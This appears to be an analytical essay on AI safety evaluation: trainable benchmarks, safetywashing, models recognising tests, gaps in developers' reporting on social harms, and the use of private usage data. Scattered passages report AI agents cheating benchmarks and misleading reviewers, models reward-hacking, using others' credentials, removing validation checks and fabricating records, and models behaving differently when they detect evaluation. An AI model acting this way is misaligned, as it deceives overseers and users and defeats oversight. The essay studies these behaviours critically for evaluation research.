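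Language models have also made the prediction harder to test, because they can grade almost anything someone can describe, even a child's growing dependence on a chatbot, as in CAREBench. It is still hard to grade harms that a transcript doesn't show, such as a worker's loss of autonomy, and harms that develop slowly. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that harder failures may appear only during days of agentic work. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than ability, for which feedback is easier to get.

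### Familiar tests and new ones

The evidence on new tests is better, though mixed. For each of the ten failures, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents, and the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten. The chosen methods also did better than the baseline for almost every failure and length of conversation on Petri, an open-source tool that stages conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Petri is the more independent test because the researchers had used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods.

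When the agents optimised against only one benchmark, however, the improvement did not generalise. Using several different tests of the same failure largely solved this problem, which Goodhart's law describes. An improvement on a single well-known benchmark such as BBQ is therefore weak evidence of a real fix, especially if the developer doesn't disclose what it trained on.

The monitors caught agents cheating to raise their scores in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, an agent used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer. Some cases fell into more than one group. None of the 39 was among the methods that the researchers reported.

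A less reassuring case comes from peralice (2026), whose LessWrong forum post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* reports tests with "honeypots", tasks with a planted opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, cheated in about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had an accidental flaw, and peralice judged that it exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 did. The critics would predict this pattern of large improvement on recognisable traps and little elsewhere. However, the work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

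Outside testing by the startup Gray Swan gives the developers some support. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates of reward hacking, which means exploiting gaps in a scoring system without doing the task. Across 25 scenarios, the rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Opus 5.5 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A gap that wide suggests that some companies have reduced the behaviour. But Opus 5.5's rate was about 30% on peralice's tests, so the measured rate depends heavily on which opportunities to cheat the tester provides.

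Training with graders can also teach a model to behave differently when it expects to be graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed graded tasks. The model learned to cheat on such tasks but still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. When the researchers added a prompt about grading and made a grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused. Expecting a grade made this model behave worse, so a developer can't assume that it will always make a model look safer.

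### Harms without a grader

Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or seemed too minor in weaker models. Without a benchmark, their agents have nothing to optimise, so automated repair does not cover these failures, though people could still test for them by other means.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits in which AI agents with a large computing budget search for failures. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the agents found models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating records without telling the user. Because the agents search for failures, their findings don't show how often these things happen in ordinary use.

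Developers can also add a harm to their fixed tests after a public failure, as happened with sycophancy after the GPT-4o episode. So the prediction that ungraded harms disappear is too strong. It is more defensible to predict that they go unmeasured until an incident or audit brings them to a developer's attention, by which time they may have hurt somebody.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

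A safety score can also improve when nobody has trained against the test. Ren and colleagues, many of them at the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, examined this in 2024. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting gains in ability as gains in safety.

They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They rescaled the scores so that each test had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests along which the models differ most:

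Capability score of a model = (weight of test 1 × its rescaled score on test 1) + … + (weight of test 12 × its rescaled score on test 12)

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the models. Ren and colleagues adjusted every safety score so that higher meant safer. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no consistent relationship, and −100% means the reverse order. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

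| Safety benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| ETHICS (recognising everyday moral norms) | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 81.2% |
| BBQ, when the passage contains the answer | 76.8% |
| BBQ, when the passage leaves the answer open | −37.3% |
| Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| MACHIAVELLI (avoiding power-seeking in text games) | −46.1% |
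| Avoiding sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the benchmarks tracked capability. TruthfulQA, the public dataset that developers used most often to measure safety in the 2024 releases described earlier, was almost a test of capability. Ren and colleagues also criticise Google DeepMind for reporting results on the BBQ questions whose answers are in the passage as a safety measure, although BBQ included those questions as a comparison for the ambiguous ones.

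A benchmark can be useful even if its scores correlate highly with capability. A model that knows more medicine will probably give fewer parents the wrong dose of paracetamol, and they benefit whether or not safety work caused the improvement. But a company that reports such a gain needs further evidence to credit its safety work. At the bottom of the table, more capable models did worse on sycophancy and weapons knowledge. This is awkward for the critics, because a company looking only for tests that would make its next model look good would have avoided both.

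Desai and colleagues' later finding about BBQ, described earlier, supports part of the study. The sycophancy result may have changed, because OpenAI (2025) claimed, based on its own assessment, that GPT-5 had improved substantially on sycophancy. A correlation across models depends partly on what developers were training for at the time, and Ren and colleagues recommend rechecking it as methods change.

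Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the same model before and after training and by rejecting methods that reduce its ability, so a larger model can't explain their gains. Ren and colleagues doubt that such precautions last once a benchmark becomes popular, because making the model more capable is often an easier way to raise the score.

### Why a developer wants a trainable test

Defenders reply that engineers have little use for a measure that can't guide a fix. Engineers who hear that a model "undermines trust" need examples of the failure and some way to tell whether a change has helped. Training requires the same things, so it is unsurprising that useful tests can be trained against.

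Chen and colleagues' results show how useful such tests can be. According to Anthropic, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The 28 human researchers had an average of 2.5 years in AI safety and up to eight hours each to propose a method. They could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the automated researchers' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. Progress was smaller on sycophancy, where the complete system closed only 23% and 29% of the gap in two runs.

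In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of the stronger Opus 4.8 on all ten failures together. After about 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released after full alignment training. The researchers did not test whether such gains last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

A version of the work on Anthropic's blog is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's wording, "well-characterized", is more accurate because the experiment strongly supports trainable tests where good tests already exist, but doesn't help with a harm that nobody has defined.

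Developers also deliberately keep some signals out of training. OpenAI said in September 2026 that its automated graders do not have access to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, during reinforcement learning. If a grader penalized suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to write innocent reasoning and misbehave anyway, and the company would lose a way of detecting the misbehavior. This counts against the strongest form of the critics' claim, because OpenAI could train against the signal and says it chooses to keep it as a measure. Outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's account. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an outside research group's six-week review, agreed in November 2026, of the scope and quality of the company's internal alignment tests.

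### When the model recognises the test

In early December 2026, OpenAI reported that each new generation of its models is better at recognising tests, according to Infobae. Stronger models notice synthetic data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Such details can reveal even a simulation built from real conversations.

Training may be one reason models recognise tests. In earlier research, OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about matters such as tests and grading as it trained them to be more capable. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the American level within months. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports Anthropic's warning that its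 models may recognise tests more often than its researchers can detect.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that models at OpenAI behaved worse in a test than in real use, whereas the usual fear is that they will behave well only while being tested. The study compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. According to Infobae, all six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs and in 5% to 24% of the real cases.

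The models' guesses about the test's purpose mattered more. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. Hsu and Arnesen also tested the cause experimentally. Telling the agent that it was being tested made no significant difference to its success rate, but naming the right objective substantially raised the rate and naming the wrong one substantially lowered it. A model trained to ignore planted instructions may mistake a genuine warning for one of them, so training for one safety test could lower its score on another. The test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models is a small sample.

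Fable 5.2 seems to have reacted to a hint of this kind. In one of peralice's honeypots, a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line lowered the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%.

These findings support the critics in one respect, because a better score on a fixed test could mean that the model has worked out what the test is for. They also weaken a remedy the critics favour, which is for a university or regulator to write a new test. A model may recognise that one too, particularly if the university or regulator has no real working environment to copy. Defenders can point out that OpenAI found the gap and published it, and that its test made its models look worse than they were in use. But the gap also means that OpenAI's test scores alone can't establish how its models behave in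 real work. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI is starting to track the gap directly.

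## Which harms do developers' reports leave out?

OpenAI could find a gap between its tests and real use because it was already testing for the behaviour. Other harms never appear in a developer's report, and to identify them a researcher needs a list drawn up by someone else. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used a list that Irene Solaiman and others published in 2023. It covers seven social impacts: bias, sensitive content (such as hate speech), unequal performance across groups of users, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. Solaiman works at Hugging Face, which releases some models, so the list does not come entirely from outside the industry.

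Between July and October 2025, the researchers collected what developers had published when they released 186 models. They also collected 248 later sources, most of them peer-reviewed papers and leaderboards by third parties. Volunteers scored the sources for detail. A source got 0 if it had nothing specific on an impact, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the test. When two volunteers scored the same item independently, they chose the same score 85% of the time.

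The scale measures how much a developer reports about its tests, not how good they are. A full account of a poor bias test would score 3, while a careful test that the company kept private would score 0. Reuel and colleagues left out biosecurity and similar subjects, so even detailed reporting on biological weapons would not raise a company's score. They also left out effects on society that depend on how people use a model, such as growing inequality.

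### How far behind are developers?

Developers' own results averaged 0.77, and third parties' averaged 2.64. Part of this difference comes from how the researchers assigned scores. They gave every release report seven scores, so a report that covered only bias got six zeros. A third-party paper on bias apparently got only a bias score. Two-thirds of the 1,302 scores for release reports were zeros. Without them, the average would be about 1.7, still well below 2.64.

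The overall figure of 0.77 also overstates how much detail the release reports gave someone choosing a model at launch. Those reports averaged 0.36 for government bodies, 0.56 for both companies and non-profits, and 0.77 for academic groups. Weighting these averages by the number of models gives about 0.56 overall. The published 0.77 matches the study's other figures if it also includes results that developers released later, which tended to be more detailed.

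| Impact | Release reports scoring zero | Third-party scores in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 154 |
| Unequal performance | 65% | 386 |
| Bias | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

Outsiders did a lot to make up for what developers left out about bias and sensitive content, though mostly for popular American and Chinese models. They did nothing to fill the gap on labour, which only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) covered. Outsiders can test whether a model produces insults by prompting it, but they can't learn from its answers how much the people who labelled its training data were paid.

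Scores also differed by developer. Google's release reports averaged 1.30 across the seven impacts, Meta's 1.18, OpenAI's 0.74 and Anthropic's 0.51, while xAI's three releases scored zero on all seven. These companies make broadly similar products, so the technology alone can't explain why some report so much less.

### What developers stopped reporting

Reporting on bias and environmental cost has declined. The yearly averages below combine the quarterly ones that Reuel and colleagues give for release reports.

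| Year | Releases | Bias | Environmental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 2025 (to September) | 47 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

Reuel and colleagues date the fall in environmental reporting to after the third quarter of 2023, but by these averages most of the fall had happened by then. Bias reporting declined unevenly, rebounding to 1.09 in the last quarter. It also declined within individual companies. Meta gave detailed bias results for its early models, OPT and the first two versions of Llama, but only vague remarks for its most recent model in the study.

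To find out why, the researchers interviewed ten people. One, who works on model design at an American company, said bias was "not a priority right now" and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Another company employee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said firms report nothing about it because they don't want to look bad.

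Concern for their reputation can also lead companies to test for harms. A university researcher said that companies concentrate on toxic output because they already manage it as a corporate risk, whereas bias and unequal performance threaten their reputation less. A screenshot of a chatbot insulting a customer is embarrassing in a way that slightly worse answers to speakers of a minority language probably aren't.

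These interviews are better evidence of which motives are possible than of how common they are. The paper describes the interviewees as representatives of model developers, but its appendix lists five people at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. The researchers recruited them through their own contacts and those contacts' recommendations. Under the interview guide, interviewers were to show people charts of the trends before asking for explanations, so some answers may be guesses about other companies.

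### No method, or an unwelcome answer?

A developer may leave out a harm because nobody has a good way to measure it, or because the result would be embarrassing. More research could supply a missing method, but a company that already has an embarrassing figure needs a reason to publish it, such as a legal duty.

Environmental impact is a good test case because developers used to report it. Free tools such as CodeCarbon estimate emissions from the hardware and running time. Meta's reporting on it averaged 2.75 out of 3 over eight releases, so a large company could evidently report it. Anthropic scored zero over nine releases and Mistral zero over eleven. Mistral and Google published environmental figures for Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 roughly six to eighteen months after releasing them.

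Emissions can be hard for developers to report. One interviewee pointed out that they depend on where a data centre is, and that some firms that rent out computing power won't disclose the location. But a developer could score 1 just by stating which chips it used and for how long, and at least 36 of the 47 releases in 2025 did not include this information.

The lack of a method therefore can't explain most of the missing reporting on environmental impact. The only direct evidence that companies left it out from embarrassment is one interviewee's remark. They may instead have found that customers didn't care, or wanted to hide from competitors how much computing a model took. Part of the fall in reporting could also come from a change in who was releasing models, since academic groups and non-profits scored more than twice as high as companies on reporting this impact.

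Reuel and colleagues think privacy and labour go unreported largely because reliable methods are lacking. This is plausible for privacy, where a tester has to find out whether a model has memorised personal details from an enormous body of text. It is less convincing for labour, because a company doesn't need a new benchmark to state how many people labelled its data, in which countries and for what pay. Their paper also cites published guidelines on the fair treatment of these workers.

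Outsiders produced 465 scores for bias, so tests exist, but one interviewee objected that bias depends heavily on context. BBQ, a popular bias test, can also mislead because it tends to measure reasoning. A developer could have good reasons to distrust the available tests and still be glad of an excuse not to publish the results.

### Do research papers fill the gap?

Developers also publish research, which might cover what their release reports omit. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. The researchers used keywords and then a language model to class 1,178 of the papers as work on safety and reliability. They divided the credit for each paper by authorship,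 so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

Safety and reliability made up 16% of companies' papers and 12% of universities'. But companies increasingly focused on alignment and on testing models before release, while most research on ethics and bias came from universities. Strauss and colleagues then searched all the generative AI papers for words related to risks in actual use. The percentages below are shares of each group's total output.

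| Subject | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 papers (1.5%) | 8 papers (0.5%) |
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Sycophancy, persuasion and similar behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| All high-risk subjects | 217 (6%) | 67 (4%) |

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies "severely neglect" these risks, but the comparison with universities supports a milder criticism. Companies published relatively little on misinformation and medicine, but they devoted twice as large a share of their papers to errors as universities did. Errors make a product less useful to paying customers. The shares were about equal on sycophancy and persuasion, and none of the papers in that group covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

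The totals are also rough. The search for medical papers looked for mentions of hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so it would miss a paper that mentioned only patients. The totals also include papers unrelated to safety. The classifier put only 26% of the medical papers and 18% of the finance papers under safety and reliability. Because Strauss and colleagues excluded system cards, a company could have tested for misinformation without appearing in the table.

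They blame companies' neglect on commercial incentives and a philosophy centred on existential risk, but test neither explanation. In a rough analysis with two language models, only about 15% to 35% of papers on testing dealt substantively with models in use, and the share was about the same for companies and universities. The commercial explanation is therefore incomplete. Academics often lack records of how people use deployed models, which could explain part of their neglect without any commercial motive.

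### Safety on whose terms?

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, would think even detailed reports on all seven impacts insufficient. They made their case in "AI safety on whose terms?", a July 2023 article in *Science*. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar describes it as an argument against a narrow technical approach and for a "sociotechnical" one, which treats a model as part of a larger system of people and institutions.

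*The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes writers who say that people have used unchecked digital technologies to pursue power and profit at the expense of human rights, social justice and democracy. They conclude that making advanced AI safe includes protecting those values. According to *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (Data & Society, 2024), they also argue that the technical safety agenda can't settle how to hold AI companies accountable.

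An employer could use a model to time every worker's toilet breaks. If the model is accurate, polite and equally strict with everyone, it could pass every test of bias, toxicity and refusal, because the harm comes from the employer's power over its staff and how it uses that power.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, reached a related conclusion by mathematics. Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, report his argument from a meeting that Lazar helped to organise. Suppose that what people value has three independent parts, but a system optimises a measure that contains only two:

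True value = A + B + C

Measured value = A + B

Suppose a measure counts the interests of groups A and B but omits those of group C. If all three depend on the same resources, a system can keep raising its score by taking resources from C. Group C then misses the benefits and also ends up worse off than before. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed that, under certain assumptions, optimizing a measure that omits part of what matters eventually pushes the true value below any given level.

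This goes further than Goodhart's law because it predicts who will lose. But members of the audience pointed out that it depends on the parts being independent. A company that makes its model smaller to save money will also use less electricity, even if it never measures emissions.

Two projects at the same workshop suggest that other people would choose different rules from developers. Google DeepMind held focus groups with people from four marginalised groups in the United States, and Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project consulted about 1,000 Americans. Both produced rules that differed significantly from the developers' own. A model that Anthropic trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on the company's own rules and showed slightly less bias on BBQ. Some of the audience doubted that the focus groups gave the rules democratic legitimacy, because a leading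 developer had run them and its researchers had written up the results.

### Replies to Lazar and Nelson

One reply to the example of the toilet breaks is that if the harm lies in what the employer does, labour law should deal with it, and nobody should expect to find it in a system card. Albergotti, a technology journalist, compares this with the American agency for workplace safety, which protects workers from physical harm and isn't responsible for discrimination, retraining or carbon emissions. This is a fair defence of leaving surveillance out of a model's test results, but it doesn't cover the energy used in training or the pay of data labellers, for which the developer is at least partly responsible.

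Others could say that outsiders are better placed to measure some harms. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that the expertise needed to reduce harm often lies outside the companies that build models. The plentiful, detailed third-party work on bias and sensitive content supports this. But outsiders can measure only what they can observe, as the labour row of the table shows.

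Some people also think that preventing catastrophe should come first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about extinction from AI, told Albergotti that keeping AI from killing everyone and making sure banks use it to lend fairly are different projects and need different names. He suspects that some critics broaden the word "safety" to end work on preventing extinction. Nelson answered that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had always used the word broadly, and that the narrowing was recent.

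Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* takes a middle position, keeping unlikely catastrophes in view while giving more prominence to risks that people can already measure and reduce. That would help with bias and emissions, but emotional dependence on chatbots could go unaddressed until someone has a good test for it. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that current harms and existential risk may compete for attention less than safety advocates have feared, because public concern about jobs and surveillance could also draw attention to existential risk.

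If a catastrophe is likely enough, it makes sense to assign more researchers to the risk of biological weapons than to bias. But publishing computing hours and payments to data labellers would hardly delay that work, because a company already has those figures in its records.

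## Does private usage data give developers a better claim to set priorities?

Developers also hold records of people's conversations with their models, and outsiders see very few of them. An outside tester can invent a question about medicine for a feverish three-year-old and check the dose in the answer, but can't learn from this how many parents ask such questions, what details they leave out, or how the conversation continues after a bad answer.

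*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used such records to look for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. The four researchers, two of them at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Software development made up about 40% of use, and fewer than 1% of those conversations carried a moderate or severe risk of this kind, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. When a conversation distorted a user's view of reality, the problem usually grew over many turns, as the user looked for confirmation and built on each reply. A test made of single prompts would miss this pattern. A count of complaints would also miss risky conversations, because in a separate set that users had rated, the risky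 ones got more thumbs-up ratings than average.

### How Clio works

Sharma and colleagues relied on Clio, a tool that Anthropic built to study conversations without having staff read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the process:

1. A program counts simple features of each conversation, such as the number of turns. A language model extracts others, such as the language used and a short summary of what the user wanted, under instructions to omit private details.
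2. Software turns each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then groups those that lie close together.
3. Clio discards any group that contains too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again omitting private details.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any group that still reveals something private.
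6. A model sorts the groups into broader categories for analysts to browse.

An analyst might find a group of conversations called "Advise on medicine doses for young children" and see how large it is and whether it is growing. With 2024 models, processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

To measure accuracy, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on a similar set about 18 harmful topics. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this partly to Claude's reluctance to write or handle such material, and partly to overlap between the topics. Staff also checked summaries of 200 real conversations and judged 96% accurate. An automated privacy checker found identifying information in about 10% of 5,000 raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions.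 Anthropic ran all these checks itself, and Claude models did much of the work. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, challenges the privacy protection by studying how to extract private information from Clio's output.

Anthropic has used Clio to find problems that its other safeguards missed. One was a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful but often missed translations of sexually explicit text. For safety investigations like these, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts.

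### What OpenAI counted

The best-known figures from private usage data come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many people show signs of a mental health crisis or an unhealthy attachment in a given week.

| Subject | What OpenAI counted | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | Possible signs of a mental health emergency | 0.07% | 0.01% |
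| Suicide | Users: explicit signs of possible planning or intent. Messages: explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance | Signs of possibly heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Some people fall into more than one row, so adding the rows would overstate the total. The suicide row also uses a broader definition for messages than for users.

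OpenAI wrote the definitions in guides it calls taxonomies and had outside mental health experts review them. More than 170 clinicians contributed to the wider project in ways such as writing ideal answers or rating replies. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Those rates apply to judgments of ChatGPT's replies and don't measure how reliably anyone could tell that a user was in crisis.

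A year later, OpenAI released a public benchmark that *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) describes as the work of more than 80 licensed experts. It measures how well models reply in realistic conversations about mental health, including everyday ones, so it doesn't update the estimates of how many people are in distress. OpenAI had warned in 2025 that those estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods improved.

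### Why small errors matter when a harm is rare

Most people who use ChatGPT in a given week show no sign of suicidal planning. Even a detector that rarely flags one of them by mistake can produce many false alarms, because there are so many of them.

Reported rate = true rate × share of cases caught + (1 − true rate) × share of other users wrongly flagged

Suppose the true rate is 0.15%, and the detector catches 90% of cases but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it finds 1,350 of the 1,500 real cases and wrongly flags about 999 of the other 998,500 users. The reported rate is about 0.235%, and roughly four in ten of the flagged users are false alarms.

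With a billion weekly users, a true rate of 0.15% means 1.5 million people. In the next table, that true rate and the 90% detection rate stay fixed, and only the share of other users wrongly flagged changes.

| Other users wrongly flagged | Reported rate | Flags that are false | Apparent number of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.145% | 7% | 1.45 million |
| 0.1% | 0.235% | 43% | 2.35 million |
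| 0.2% | 0.335% | 60% | 3.35 million |

If a fifth of users were affected instead, the middle detector would report about 18%, and fewer than one flag in 200 would be false.

Errors can also change which of two harms looks more common. Suppose OpenAI's figures of 0.07% for psychosis or mania and 0.15% for suicidal planning were the shares of users that two detectors flagged, and each detector caught 90% of cases. If the psychosis detector made no false alarms and the suicide detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of users who were not planning suicide, the true rates would be about 0.078% for psychosis or mania and 0.056% for suicidal planning, reversing their order.

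In a footnote to its post, OpenAI acknowledges that catching a useful share of cases means tolerating some false positives, and compares this to screening for a rare disease. But the post gives no figures for false positives or missed cases and doesn't state whether the published rates correct for them.

Sharma and colleagues published more about their classifier, but not quite enough to establish how accurate it is. They found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.04% of the conversations without that risk, about half of the cases it found would be false alarms. When they compared it with human ratings on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human's, but a classifier that rated every moderate conversation as severe could also meet that standard.

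The definition can matter as much as the errors. Someone who tells ChatGPT that they sometimes wish they wouldn't wake up has expressed something like a suicidal thought but no plan. A small change in the guide's wording could include or exclude a very large number of such people.

### Does the most frequent harm come first?

Tamkin and colleagues argue that tests before release can check only for problems people have already thought of, and that patterns in real use can inform later tests. Developers with usage data can claim to put the most frequent harms first, while outside testers have to guess which harms those are. OpenAI provides some evidence that this happens. When it published its estimates, it also said it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models.

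However, OpenAI first "defined several areas of interest" and then measured how common three chosen problems were. The data couldn't be used to rank them against problems that nobody had counted, such as people losing their savings after bad financial advice. Clio is less limited in this way because it derives its groups from the conversations. But an analyst still chooses which feature to extract, and a group about financial advice doesn't show whether the advice was bad.

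Outsiders can't check the counting either. Sharma and colleagues published their classifiers' complete instructions, so other researchers can dispute the threshold for "severe" and try the instructions on other transcripts, but they can't repeat the count on Claude's users. The same problem affects claims of progress. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory replies in mental health conversations by 65% in real traffic. On its automated test, the share of satisfactory replies rose from 27% to 92%, so unsatisfactory ones fell by nearly 90%. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that OpenAI built the new tests around cases its models were handling badly, and that error rates on them don't represent average use. The figure for real traffic is therefore more informative for users, but only OpenAI can verify it.

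Ranking harms by frequency ignores severity, as did the prevalence correction for refusal rates, so a mild harm can rank high because it is common. Tamkin and colleagues themselves warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare but very consequential behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. A company that set its priorities by Clio alone would work hard on bad relationship advice and ignore biological weapons. Developers don't set priorities this way, but their reason for working on biological weapons has to come from a threat model, which outsiders can write too.

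Other people are harmed without using the product. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, distorted beliefs were most often about what another person thought or intended, and Claude sometimes called that person "toxic" or "narcissistic". A partner who loses a relationship as a result appears in the records only as the user describes them. The published results from Clio and from Sharma and colleagues cover only consumer accounts, so they would not include an employer who used a model through a business account to time workers' toilet breaks, or the workers themselves.

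Finally, the company decides what to publish. Tamkin and colleagues admit that developers face competitive pressure to keep usage data private even when releasing it would serve the public. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, more bluntly attributes much of the public's ignorance to the "intentional opacity" of big technology companies. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing its October 2025 estimates, because any company would be reluctant to announce that perhaps a million of its users show signs of suicidal planning.

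OpenAI's first report on teenagers, from October 2026, gave reassuring figures. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that average and adds that less than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for more than three hours in a row. On the same day, Common Sense Media published a test of more than a dozen accounts on the teenage version. It found that ChatGPT often alerted parents late, or not at all, when suicide, self-harm or eating disorders came up on those accounts. OpenAI objected that much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. OpenAI's records might show how often real alerts fail, which neither a dozen or so test accounts nor an average usage time can show.

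Private usage data gives developers a better claim to say how often something happens, if others can check the definitions and errors. Whether to prioritize a common mild harm over a rare terrible one depends on values and on people the records leave out.

### What outsiders can study

WildChat, the public collection of about a million conversations that Yu and colleagues used, came from people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free through Hugging Face. Another public collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M, came from a site where visitors compare two models' answers. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on both and found that programming was common, as it was among Claude's users. But WildChat also contained many requests to write prompts for an image generator, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contained many attempts to test what models would and wouldn't do, so neither is a good guide to how often an ordinary user asks about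 medicine or suicide.

Donated conversations come closer to ordinary use. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) uses chat histories donated by 300 people who obtained their own records from OpenAI under European data protection law. These conversations averaged 6.0 turns, compared with 1.7 and 2.6 in two other datasets. They also allow researchers to follow the same person over time, which Sharma and colleagues could not do because privacy restrictions limited them to one transcript at a time. The donors may be unusually keen users, though, since 60% of participants preferred AI tools to search engines for finding information.

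People also choose which conversations to donate. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses donated transcripts from the companion apps Replika and Character.AI. The researchers started with 553 and kept 145 after removing very short exchanges and role-play unrelated to the user's real identity. Donors may well withhold their most embarrassing conversations, so the paper adds 386 transcripts from a study in which 110 people talked to a chatbot every week for four weeks. These participants did not choose which conversations to donate, but people who chat on a researcher's schedule may not behave as they would alone at night.

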